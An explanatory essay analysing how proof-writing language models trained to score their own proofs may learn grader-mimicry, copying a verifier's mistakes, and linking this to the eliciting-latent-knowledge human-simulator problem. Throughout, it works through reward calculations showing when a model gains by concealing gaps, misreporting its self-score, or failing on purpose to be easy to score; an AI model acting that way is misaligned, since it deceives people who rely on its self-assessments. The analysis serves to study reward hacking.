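# Truth-Tracking and Grader-Mimicry in Proof Models Trained to Check Their Own Proofs

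## How is a proof model trained to grade its own proofs?

A proof model is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose rather than in formal code that a computer program could check line by line. Since late 2025, some developers have also trained these models to critique and score their own proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail. The proof generator (the model that writes the proof) follows its proof with a critique, called the self-analysis, that ends in a self-score. A second model, the verifier, also scores the proof. Training rewards the generator for a proof that the verifier rates highly, and also for a self-score that matches the verifier's.

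*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, reports a verifier mistake from NVIDIA's own testing. One candidate proof was meant to show that a certain value was the best possible, but it relied on an invalid symmetry under permutation of columns, and an explicit counterexample refutes the claimed optimum. Three versions of NVIDIA's model graded this proof eight times each, and all 24 judgments gave it full marks. A jury of three models from other companies gave it 0 out of 7.

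NVIDIA's generator did not have to grade that proof for reward. If it had, and had found the bad step while checking, the accurate self-score would have been 0, but it would have needed to give itself a 1 to match the verifier.

A generator is truth-tracking if its self-scores follow the real state of the proof, including on proofs that the verifier gets wrong. In grader-mimicry, the self-scores instead follow the verdict that the verifier is likely to give, even where that verdict is wrong. Both behaviours produce the same score on every proof that the verifier grades correctly, so either could lead to a high rate of agreement between generator and verifier. The generator may also miss a bad step for the same reason that the verifier did, and score the proof 1 without mimicking the verifier. From outside, this shared blind spot looks the same as mimicry.

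The bad symmetry step is a gap, meaning a step that is false or unjustified, so that the proof as written does not establish its claim. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a comparison of human and model graders on university-level proofs, includes proofs with unjustified steps. Their arguments about a graph work only if the graph is connected, which the proofs never assume. The human expert gave such proofs half marks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9 and overlooked the missing assumption.

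### Why a proof in prose needs a grader

Much of the training that made language models good at mathematics used problems with a short final answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trainer samples completions from the model for a set of problems, and a deterministic function checks each one. If the answer to a problem is 204, this function can be one line of code that compares two numbers. The reward is positive for a correct completion and zero otherwise. A standard algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely.

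That line of code cannot check the reasoning above the number. Shao and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or through errors that happen to cancel, and *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects case studies of this on olympiad problems. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvancedMathBench* that final-answer checking cannot determine whether a proof is valid, and they excluded true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from their benchmark because a model can guess the answers. The problem is more basic for many theorems, such as the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, because they have no final answer to check.

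Models trained on final answers were poor judges of their own proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested the reasoning models of early 2025 on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human contestants usually have a clear sense of whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions were two attempts at a single problem. Those models are long out of date, but months later Shao and colleagues reported that answer-trained models still often declared incorrect proofs valid, even when the logical flaws were obvious.

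Formal languages are one way to check proofs automatically. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle guarantee that a proof is correct once it compiles, but a person or a model must write the whole argument in the assistant's own language. A proof in prose needs a reader instead, and human readers cannot keep up with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's training run took 128 problems at a time and sampled 16 attempts at each, which makes 2,048 proofs to grade per batch. So developers replace the deterministic checker with a trained model and use its score as the reward. The rest of the training setup stays the same, but the reward can now be wrong about the mathematics, and the training algorithm uses wrong scores in the same way as right ones.

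### Training the verifier on expert scores

DeepSeek's team began with 17,503 problems from the contest collections of the website Art of Problem Solving, and favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. One of the company's general reasoning models wrote the candidate proofs. It had no special training in theorem proving and its drafts came out short and full of errors, so the team prompted it to rework them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs on three levels:

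| Score | What the proof looks like |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every logical step clearly justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall logic, with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | Fatal logical errors or critical gaps |

Under the rubric in the verifier's prompt, a proof that cites a paper can score 1 only if it also proves the result it cites. The score therefore measures how well the text works as a self-contained proof. A proof can still score 0.5 even if the theorem is true and the idea behind the proof is good.

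Each item in the resulting dataset holds a problem, a proof and the expert's score, s. The verifier starts out as a language model with some fine-tuning on mathematical and coding problems. It receives the problem, the proof and the rubric, without a reference solution, because the team wanted a grader that would also work on open problems. It writes an analysis that sets out any issues it has found, and then its own score, s′. Its reward is:

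R_score(s′, s) = 1 − |s′ − s|

An exact match earns 1, a miss by one level earns 0.5, and a miss by two levels earns 0. The team multiplied this score by a format reward, R_format, which is 1 if the output has the required phrases and a score in the required place, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt the same item several times, compares the rewards within the group, and makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

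This reward depends on the score, not on the critique above it. Suppose that a proof omits a case in its fourth step and an expert has scored it 0. If the verifier misses the omission, objects to a sound induction in the second step, and outputs 0, it still receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues recognised this as a serious problem, because a verifier could earn the full reward on any flawed proof while reporting invented issues, which are faults that the proof does not have.

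Kong and colleagues found that current general-purpose models sometimes reject an invalid proof for a wrong or incomplete reason. They had the models judge 888 proofs and compared the results with an expert's analysis of each. The share of invalid proofs the models handled correctly was 12.3 percentage points lower on average when their rationale also had to agree with the expert's than when only the verdict counted.

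DeepSeek's remedy was a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether a critique is accurate and whether it justifies the score at the end. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality, and the team trained the meta-verifier to reproduce those ratings by the same kind of reward. Its rating then became a third factor in the verifier's own reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

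Because the factors are multiplied, a critique in which every complaint is false now receives no reward, even if it gives the proof the right score. The team trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert ratings so that one model could grade both proofs and critiques of proofs.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, which had just been used as part of the reward. Some of the gain may therefore reflect critiques that suit this grader, and the two figures don't show how much. Human ratings of critiques from before and after would have been stronger evidence. The meta-verifier that Kong and colleagues used is more trustworthy, because it compares each critique with an expert's written analysis of the same proof, and it agreed with human assessors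 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is given only the problem, the proof and the critique.

Under its instructions, DeepSeek's meta-verifier assesses only the defects that a critique reports and ignores any praise. If a critique finds no errors, the meta-verifier must treat its analysis of errors as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious ones. This rule makes sense when the verifier is the model in training, because a verifier that passes a bad proof already gets a lower R_score for disagreeing with the expert's score. R_meta guards against invented issues, and R_score is left to deal with missed gaps, meaning real gaps in proofs that the verifier accepts. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the experts' scores.

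### Turning the verifier on the generator

Once the team had a verifier, it first trained the generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the only reward. When asked for a proof and an assessment of it in a single response, the generator tended to declare its proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. It could repair a proof when given the verifier's critique, but it did not apply the same rigour to its own work unprompted.

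So the team made self-assessment part of what the generator has to do for its reward. The generator writes a proof, Y, and then a self-analysis, Z, in the verifier's format and under the verifier's rubric. The self-analysis ends with the self-score, s′. The reward for the whole response is:

R = R_format · (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) · R_meta(Z)

R_format is 1 if both parts of the response have the required form, and otherwise the response earns nothing. R_Y is the verifier's score of the proof, the same quantity as s. R_Z, the reward for the self-analysis, is the product of two factors. The first is the formula from the verifier's training, 1 − |s′ − s|, which now measures how close the generator's self-score is to the verifier's score. The second, R_meta(Z), is a rating of the written critique, which the verifier also supplies in its second role as meta-verifier. The weights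 on R_Y and R_Z add up to 1, and the proof counts for about three times as much as the self-analysis.

Suppose a proof has a fatal error and the verifier catches it, so s is 0. A generator that gives this proof a perfect score receives a reward of 0, while one that reports the error accurately and scores the proof 0 receives 0.24. If the flaw is minor and s is 0.5, a perfect self-score brings a reward of 0.50 and an accurate report brings 0.62. A sound proof with a self-score of 1 receives the full 1.00. Shao and colleagues conclude that the formula rewards faithful acknowledgement of errors over false claims of correctness, and that a good strategy for the generator is to find and fix as many issues as it can before it answers. Their conclusion holds in these examples, all of which assume that the verifier scored the proof correctly.

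Between the two stages of training, the letter s changes its source.

| | Training the verifier | Training the generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model writes | A critique and score of somebody else's proof | A proof, then a critique and score of it |
| Predicted score, s′ | The verifier's score | The generator's self-score |
| Target score, s | An expert's score | The verifier's score |
| Rating of the critique, R_meta | The meta-verifier's rating | The verifier's rating, in its role as meta-verifier |

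In the first stage, mathematicians assign the score s, except in the last two rounds of training, when an automatic labelling procedure does. In the second stage, the verifier assigns s, and no human score enters the generator's reward. The formula 1 − |s′ − s| is the same in both stages, but it now measures agreement with a model that learned from experts instead of agreement with the experts themselves. For the proof with the bad symmetry step, s is 1, so the formula gives its largest value at s′ = 1, whatever the generator found when it checked the proof. The other factor doesn't help, because a critique that reports no errors satisfies the meta-verifier's rules by default.

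Shao and colleagues write that a reliable verifier makes it possible to "teach proof generators to evaluate proofs as the verifier does", and they describe the method as making the model explicitly aware of its reward function. As long as the verifier is right, this is the same as teaching a generator to evaluate proofs correctly. They had confidence in the verifier because a proof is more likely to be valid when repeated attempts at verification find no issues. That is sensible as a matter of probability, but repeated attempts can all miss the same fault, as 24 attempts by three related models did in the NVIDIA case.

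The generator and verifier in DeepSeek's system are also closely related. In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first, then started the generator from the verifier's checkpoint, a saved copy of its parameters. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the proving and grading abilities of the previous round. A new generator therefore begins with the verifier's way of reading a proof already in its weights. This is an efficient and sensible way to give the generator real skill at finding errors. It also means that the generator need not learn to predict the verifier from scratch, and that the two have a fair chance of missing the same faults. The shared origin makes truth-tracking, mimicry and shared blind spots all more likely, so it is harder to tell which of them lies behind a given self-score.

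### What the prompt asks for

The generator receives a prompt, much of which concerns honesty, but not the reward formula. The prompt sets out the full scoring rubric and tells the model that it can already rate its own solutions, which is fair because the generator began as the verifier. It asks the model to refine its solution until it can make no further progress, then evaluate the key steps and any steps that raised doubts. The model must explain why it doubted a correct step and why that step holds, or, if a step is wrong, what the error is and how it affects the solution.

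Under the prompt's rules, the model may give its proof a score of 1 only if it finds no issues. If it finds a problem it cannot fix, the prompt describes presenting the problem openly as "totally ok". The worst response is a wrong solution that the model lies about, or claims is correct without checking carefully. A wrong solution is better if the model has identified its errors. The passage ends with the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

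Under the prompt's instructions, the model should base its self-score on what its own checking has found, which is truth-tracking. The prompt mentions that the solution will be rated under the same rubric, but doesn't instruct the model to predict that rating. The reward, however, includes the penalty described in the warning only if the verifier has marked the proof down, so the generator isn't penalized for claiming that a proof is correct when the verifier has missed a gap in it. The instructions and the reward presumably agree on most proofs and differ on the ones the verifier gets wrong. Which of them influences the trained model more is an empirical question.

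DeepSeek reused the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2 in V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant of its next release, according to a passage from the technical report that Willison quotes in his weblog post *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Moshkov and colleagues at NVIDIA used that variant as the judge when they picked problems for their own reinforcement learning. They also largely followed DeepSeek's reward design, but they set the weight on the proof to 1 and the weight on the self-analysis to 0, so the model earned nothing for agreeing with its verifier. They fine-tuned a second version of the model on proofs written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those proofs had to include a self-evaluation section, so this version learned to write self-evaluations by imitating another model's.

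## When does the reward pay for repeating the verifier's mistake?

The NVIDIA example is extreme because all 24 judgments on the flawed proof agreed. A verifier samples its answers, so it can pass a flawed proof on one reading and reject it on the next. The generator has to choose its self-score without access to the verdict, and whether an honest score gets the higher reward depends on how often the verifier makes its mistake on that proof. Shao and colleagues do not calculate this, so the figures below are new calculations from their reward formula. They show which behaviour the formula rewards more, and are not observations of any trained model.

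### The best self-score is the median

Suppose first that R_meta, the rating of the written critique, is the same whatever the generator writes. The self-score then affects the reward only through 1 − |s′ − s|, so the generator does best by minimizing the average distance between its score and the verifier's. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out which forecast is best under each way of scoring errors. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) states that the median minimizes expected absolute error and the mean minimizes expected squared error. DeepSeek's formula uses absolute error, so the best self-score is the median of the scores that the verifier would give that proof over many readings.

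For a proof that deserves 0, the median is 0 as long as the verifier gives it 0 on more than half of its readings. Mistakes on the other readings reduce the generator's reward but don't change which self-score earns the most. If the verifier errs on more than half, the median rises and the accurate score no longer earns the most. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the verifier can err more often, because the median moves only if more than half of the scores are too high or more than half are too low. If the verifier gave such a proof 0 on 30% of readings and 1 on another 30%, it would be wrong on 60% of readings, but 0.5 would still be the best self-score.

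If a proof has a fatal gap and the verifier scores it 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the proof contributes an average of 0.76 × 0.8 = 0.608 to the reward, whatever the self-score. With R_meta at 1, an honest self-score of 0 matches the verifier one time in five and adds an average of 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, while a self-score of 1 that repeats the verifier's mistake matches four times in five and adds 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192.

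| Chance that the verifier passes the flawed proof | Average reward, self-score 0 | Average reward, self-score 0.5 | Average reward, self-score 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.396 | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.656 | 0.728 | 0.800 |

Absolute error was a good choice here. With squared error, the best self-score for this proof would already move from 0 to 0.5 at a miss rate of one in four, so fairly ordinary verifier noise would reward hedging.

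The generator isn't given these probabilities. It learns from rewards on many proofs, so its best policy depends on how often the verifier passes proofs that the generator can't distinguish from one another. If the verifier catches most of the gaps that the generator can find, and the generator can't tell which ones the verifier will miss, its best policy is to report every gap it finds. Copying the verifier's mistakes increases the reward only if the generator can recognise the proofs on which the verifier usually errs.

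The training algorithm can magnify the small difference in reward that the 0.24 weight produces. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of Group Relative Policy Optimization, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 attempts all contain the same gap and the verifier passes them all, 15 might claim to be correct and earn 1.00, while the other reports the gap, scores itself 0 and earns 0.76. That reward is 3.9 standard deviations below the mean. A weight of 0.01 would give the same 3.9, because the division cancels the size of the difference. Some developers leave the division out, and then the weight does matter. When the verifier passes some proofs in a group and fails others, the proof scores differ more, and the penalty for honestly reporting a gap counts for less.

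A flaw in a grader doesn't always lead to exploitation, since a model has to produce the exploit before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of flaws in model judges, found that only 19 of 174,760 responses from its untrained model fell into any of 14 families of hacking patterns, too few for exploitation to become established at the scale of the study. Overclaiming was already present in DeepSeek's generator, which tended to call its proofs correct before the team added the self-analysis reward. The generator had to learn to stop making this claim about flawed proofs, but the reward doesn't discourage it on those that the verifier reliably passes.

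### What the critique's rating adds

The critique's rating can change, and the meta-verification rubric determines in which direction. A critique gets 0 if every defect it reports is unreasonable, and 0.5 if only some are. If it reports no defects, or only reasonable ones, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it misstates something or the score it assigns doesn't fit the defects it found. Calling a wrong step correct does not count as a misstatement, so missing a gap never lowers the rating.

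For the proof that the verifier passes 80% of the time, even a meta-verifier that applies this rubric perfectly leaves silence as the best option:

| What the generator writes | Rating of the critique | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the gap, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0.656 |
| Reports the gap, scores the proof 1 | 0.5 | 0.704 |
| Reports no gap, scores the proof 1 | 1 | 0.800 |

The middle row is a side effect of the rubric's sensible requirement that the score fit the critique. Because of it, a generator that copies the verifier's score earns more if it also leaves the gap out of its critique. When the generator instead reports a gap that the verifier missed, the same verifier, in its role as meta-verifier, may well confirm that the gap is real, but that confirmation never changes s. The formula multiplies the critique's rating of 1 by 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, so the accurate report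 earns nothing.

If the meta-verifier sometimes rejects a real gap, copying the verifier's mistake becomes the better strategy at a lower miss rate. Suppose accurate reports of this gap receive an average rating of 0.5. The break-even miss rate then drops from a half to a third. At a miss rate of 0.3, honesty still receives a slightly higher reward than copying (0.312 versus 0.300), but at 0.35 copying receives more. The break-even rate can't fall below a third, because a generator that scores the proof 0 and gives no reason still receives a rating of 0.5. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one. This is plausible when the verifier merely overlooked the gap, but less so when it has read the bad step and judged it valid.

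When the verifier reports a fault that doesn't exist, the rubric rewards honesty more than copying, provided the meta-verifier recognises the fault as false. Suppose a proof is sound, but the verifier reports a fault in it on 80% of readings and scores it 0. An honest generator reports no faults and gives itself 1, which earns 0.200 on average, and its self-analysis gives the meta-verifier no false fault to reject. To copy the verifier, the generator has to name a fault that isn't there. If the meta-verifier rejects it, the self-analysis earns nothing and the average total is 0.152.

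This protection can fail in two ways. The generator can score the sound proof 0 without naming any fault, receive a rating of 0.5 for the mismatch, and earn 0.248. The meta-verifier may also accept the supposed fault, which is quite likely if the same model keeps finding that fault when it acts as verifier. Copying the verifier's mistake then earns 0.344.

| | Missed gap | Invented issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
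| Honest critique | Reports a real gap, which the meta-verifier has to recognise | Reports nothing |
| Copied critique | Reports nothing | Names a false fault, or gives a low score without a reason |
| Verifier error rate above which copying pays | Between a third and a half | Between a half and two thirds |

The reward therefore penalizes a model less for copying the verifier's leniency than for copying its excessive strictness. Copied leniency is more dangerous for anyone who relies on the self-score, because the model then reports no errors in a bad proof.

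A rubric can penalise a critique for missing errors if the grader is told which errors the critique should have found. Kong and colleagues used a meta-verifier of this kind, both for their benchmark and as a reward for training verifiers. It is given an expert's analysis of the proof, so it can check whether a critique found all the errors that matter, which excludes any after the first fatal one. But this requires an expert to annotate every proof, which is impractical for the new proofs that a generator writes in training. DeepSeek's rubric needs no annotation, which is presumably why others reuse it. Moshkov and colleagues used it, including its exemption for missed errors, to produce 52,016 of the examples on which they fine-tuned one version of NVIDIA's model.

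### Repair instead of confession

A generator that finds a gap in its proof can repair it instead of admitting or concealing it, and Shao and colleagues list this among the incentives they intended. If the verifier reliably catches the gap, the reward favors repair, because a successful repair earns 1.00 and admitting the gap earns only 0.24.

The benefit of repairing a flawed proof shrinks as the verifier gets more lenient. Assume for simplicity that the repaired proof is sound and that the generator gives it a 1 with a clean critique. Its average reward is then the chance that the verifier passes it, and the same is true of the flawed version with the gap concealed. A repair that raises this chance from 0.3 to 1 adds 0.7 to the average reward, but one that raises it from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.2. If the verifier always passes the flawed proof, the repair adds nothing. It can even lower the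 reward, for instance if the missing argument is long and technical and the verifier rejects a step in it.

The generator's output is also limited in length. DeepSeek's generator could write up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in one attempt, and on hard competition problems it often reached that limit before it could resolve the issues it had found. A generator that can fix only one of two gaps gets more reward for fixing the one the verifier would detect.

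Still, repairing a gap is safer than confessing it. When the verifier always passes the gap, confessing it lowers the generator's reward by 0.24, while a successful repair that the verifier accepts doesn't lower the reward. A habit of fixing every gap, learned on proofs where the verifier catches them, could therefore survive on proofs where it doesn't, although the reward does nothing to maintain the habit there. If the generator finds a gap it can't fix, it again has to choose whether to confess it.

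### Proofs with a predictable score

The analysis so far holds the proof fixed and varies only the self-score. But the generator also writes the proof, so it can predict the score more accurately by writing a proof whose score is easy to predict.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, ran into this problem while training a model to write computer programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. The model earned reward for judging when its scores were close to the truth, which came from running the programs on tests. They write that if the training included pairs in which both programs were wrong, the generator could collapse into writing empty or trivially incorrect programs, because these are very easy to score near 0. To prevent this "Empty Solution Loop", they trained the judging only on pairs with at least one correct program. In a related collapse, the judge gave everything a middling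 score, so they also withheld the reward from any score more than 0.2 from the truth. Because the tests supplied the true labels, neither problem arises from errors in the grader, and a perfect proof verifier wouldn't rule them out.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, measured the effect in models that answer a question and state their confidence. When they rewarded a small model only for accurate confidence, measured by squared error, it solved 0.03% of easy mathematics problems, compared with 95.4% when rewarded for correct answers. Some of the models' answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. They also tested a mixed reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted twice the squared error. In theory, a model under this reward scores higher by failing on purpose whenever its chance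 of success is below one half. With this reward, accuracy on a question-answering dataset with some of the source passages removed fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones.

Whether the reward favours repeating the verifier's mistake depends on how it weights the proof against the self-analysis. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward of 1 for correctness minus a squared-error penalty is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. A similar check on DeepSeek's formula gives a good result at first. A blank proof with an honest self-score of 0 always earns 0.24. A real attempt that the verifier passes with probability p, where p is below one half, earns 0.24 + 0.52p on average if the model gives it a self-score of 0 and an accurate critique. The attempt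 is always better, as it would be under any weights that favour the proof over the self-analysis.

That result assumes the generator can critique its failed attempts perfectly. An accurate critique is trivial to write for a blank page and much harder for a subtle failed proof. If critiques of real attempts average 0.5, the blank page earns more whenever the attempt has less than about a 19% chance of passing. Even perfect critiques leave a milder distortion. A proof certain to get 0.5 earns 0.62, while an all-or-nothing proof with a 60% chance of a 1 earns 0.60, even though the all-or-nothing proof has the higher expected proof score. DeepSeek's generator went on to solve olympiad problems, so it evidently didn't collapse, but on very hard training problems the formula gives it some reason to fail in a way it can describe.

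Li and colleagues separate the two rewards during training. The reward for accurate confidence adjusts only the part of the output that states the confidence, and the reward for correctness adjusts only the answer. Training for a proof model could separate the rewards for the proof and the self-analysis in the same way. This would reduce the model's incentive to write proofs whose scores are easy to predict, but the self-analysis would still be rewarded for agreeing with the verifier.

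### Does a better verifier remove the incentive?

The most serious objection to this argument is that the verifier changes between rounds of training. DeepSeek used the generator's new proofs to find and correct the verifier's weaknesses. Within a round, the generator trains against a verifier whose errors don't change, but the next verifier may no longer make them.

In the last two rounds, proofs are labelled automatically. The verifier first writes n independent analyses of a proof. Each analysis that reports an issue receives m meta-assessments and counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis has found a valid issue, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof is discarded or goes to human experts.

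This corrects a lot of errors, including many of those for which copying pays. Take n = 16 and k = 3, as an illustration, and assume that the meta-assessments confirm every real gap and that no analysis invents one. A proof with a fatal gap then has these chances:

| Chance that one analysis misses the gap | Labelled 0 | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 65% | 32% | 3% |
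| 0.95 | 4% | 52% | 44% |
| 0.99 | less than 1% | 15% | 85% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The gap in the worked example, which the verifier misses 80% of the time, usually gets the right label. The next verifier learns from that label, and if it learns to catch the gap on most readings, honesty becomes the better policy again. One-off invented issues are also filtered out, since they would need support from k analyses and a majority of the meta-assessments. Running more analyses would help correct the labels for gaps the verifier catches less often, but at a miss rate of 0.99, even 64 analyses would all miss the gap about half the time.

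If the verifier never finds the gap in a proof, the proof is labeled 1, however many analyses the verifier writes. The proof also gets a 1 if one analysis finds the gap but the meta-assessments reject the finding, provided that no other analysis reports a valid issue. If the verifier consistently reports an issue that doesn't exist and the meta-assessments accept it, the proof is labeled 0 or 0.5. These labels then replace the expert's score in the verifier's training. When a proof with a real gap is labeled 1, an analysis that finds the gap and scores the proof 0 gets no reward, while one that misses the gap gets full reward. Training therefore pushes a verifier that found this gap one time in a hundred to stop finding it.

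The procedure therefore removes mistakes that the verifier makes inconsistently and keeps those it makes nearly every time. After several rounds, copying the verifier's mistake should raise the reward on fewer proofs. But on those proofs the verifier almost always makes the mistake, so an honest self-score lowers the reward by nearly the full 0.24.

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks. This is good evidence about the typical label but weaker evidence about gaps that the verifier always misses, because these could be rare enough to leave overall agreement high. A panel of different models would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Moshkov and colleagues found that NVIDIA's verifier and a jury of other companies' models both gave the system about 32 points at the 2026 olympiad, while the official graders gave it 30.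 The whole difference came from two problems that the verifier and the jury both graded too generously.

Experiments outside mathematics show a similar pattern. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training under a weak and a strong model grader on medical and science questions, using a panel of models as the reference. Under the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Under the strong grader, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close. Even with the strong grader, the panel judged 15–21% of the answers that newly earned credit during training to be incorrect in medicine and 19–28% in science, and these shares did not fall to zero as training went on.

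A more accurate verifier is not necessarily exploited less. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* cites a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which models trained against a small verifier did not exploit it, even though it failed many direct tests of its reliability as a judge. When a more accurate verifier fine-tuned from that same small model was used instead, the models trained against it did exploit it.

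## How close is this to the human-simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge?

A generator can earn reward for a wrong self-score whether or not it has noticed the gap in its proof. If it has noticed, training discourages it from sharing information that a reader of the proof needs. Alignment researchers call the general form of this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe it using an imaginary security system and explain how training can produce a model that repeats its labeller's mistakes. But a written proof is much easier to check than the situations they had in mind, and a proof model may often have no hidden knowledge to elicit.

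### The vault and its two reporters

The SmartVault is a security system that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many devices that it can combine in ways too complicated for a person to follow. Its core is a model, called the predictor, that uses the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video looks good to them. The search may find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would still rate the video highly because it shows a diamond on its pedestal.

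Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted the footage that follows. They therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence, and hope it will also answer truthfully when people can't detect the tampering.

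Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

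If people label every training case correctly, their beliefs match the truth on all of them, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. Which one results then depends on the kind of solution the training process tends to find. A labelling mistake favours the simulator, because the simulator repeats the mistake while the translator is penalised for giving the true answer.

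The parts correspond to a proof model's training roughly as follows:

| In the vault | In DeepSeek's training |
| --- | --- |
| Person who labels the videos | Verifier that scores the proofs |
| Video and actions that the person sees | Finished proof |
| Predictor's picture of the room | What the generator has learned about the proof from writing and checking it |
| Reporter | Self-analysis and self-score |
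| Tampering that people can't detect | Missed gap |
| Direct translator | Truth-tracking |
| Human simulator | Grader-mimicry |

### Training on labels with errors

Most of the 2021 analysis assumes error-free labels. Christiano and colleagues discuss errors in an appendix and give three reasons for postponing them. First, they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors. Second, training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. Third, a method that favoured the direct translator on perfect labels would also tolerate some errors, and nobody can estimate how many until such a method exists. They acknowledge that others, including the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, emphasise data errors more.

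For a proof model, the appendix is more relevant than the main analysis. The vault's labellers answer only the questions they are sure about, while DeepSeek's verifier scores every proof that the generator submits in training, and its mistakes directly affect the reward. In the appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider an error rate well below one in 10,000 tolerable if a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn honest answers. With NVIDIA's batches of 2,048 proofs, that would allow less than one mistake in about five batches.

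This standard is slightly too strict for proof training. Occasional verifier errors don't change the best self-score, so the errors that matter are those the generator could learn to predict.

One remedy in the appendix is to penalise an answer only if a person is confident that some alternative is better. A trainer could copy this by rewarding the self-score only on proofs where repeated readings by the verifier agree. That would remove a lot of noise, but it would still include the proof with the bad symmetry step, because all 24 judgments of it agreed.

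A second remedy looks more useful for proofs. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, so that the labeller can withhold judgment. DeepSeek's meta-verifier could serve as this critic if its findings could change the target score. Suppose the trainer compared the self-score with a corrected score of 0 whenever the meta-verifier confirmed a gap that the verifier had missed. On a proof that the verifier always passes, an honest report would then earn the full 0.24 for self-analysis, the same as silence earns now. This would remove the penalty for honesty about gaps that the meta-verifier confirms, but not about those it rejects, and it wouldn't reward honesty more than silence.

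The appendix also suggests searching for the few training examples that push a reporter towards simulation, then relabelling or discarding them. The search requires some cases where the simulator and the translator are known to disagree. For proofs, these cases make up the disagreement set, where the verifier's score differs from the settled expert grade.

### Where the analogy weakens

In the vault example, a person could reason perfectly from the video and still be wrong about the diamond, because the important fact is out of sight. Everything needed to check a proof is in its text, so someone who reasoned perfectly from it would find every gap. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That difficulty is mostly absent from a proof in prose,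 because the generator has to write the argument in terms that mathematicians already use.

Still, two readers of the same text can differ in what they know about it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault and tries to fool an observer. Out of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, the operator might think of three and exploit one, while the observer checks three others and finds nothing. The generator is in the operator's position. It may have tried to prove a lemma, failed, and written "clearly" in the final version. The verifier receives only the problem and the finished proof, so the failed attempts are the closest thing in proof training to an event outside the camera's view.

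Experts can also settle most disputes about a proof given enough time, whereas the 2021 analysis has to allow for tampering that no person could ever recognise. That analysis concentrates on plainly wrong answers and leaves borderline cases aside, and the same restriction makes sense here. A counterexample to a claimed optimum is a clear case, but a disagreement over whether an omitted detail should reduce a score from 1 to 0.5 is weak evidence of concealment, since the generator may read the rubric differently.

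A larger difference is in what training requires the model to learn. The predictor has to represent the tampering to do its job, because the tampering determines the video. Training doesn't push the generator to recognise a gap that the verifier always misses. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one sign they look for is that the fact matters to the model's success in training, and such a gap doesn't. The generator may still recognise it, using skills from its earlier training or from similar gaps that the verifier does catch, but this would have to be shown, whereas the set-up of the vault example already supplies the argument that the predictor knows about the tampering.

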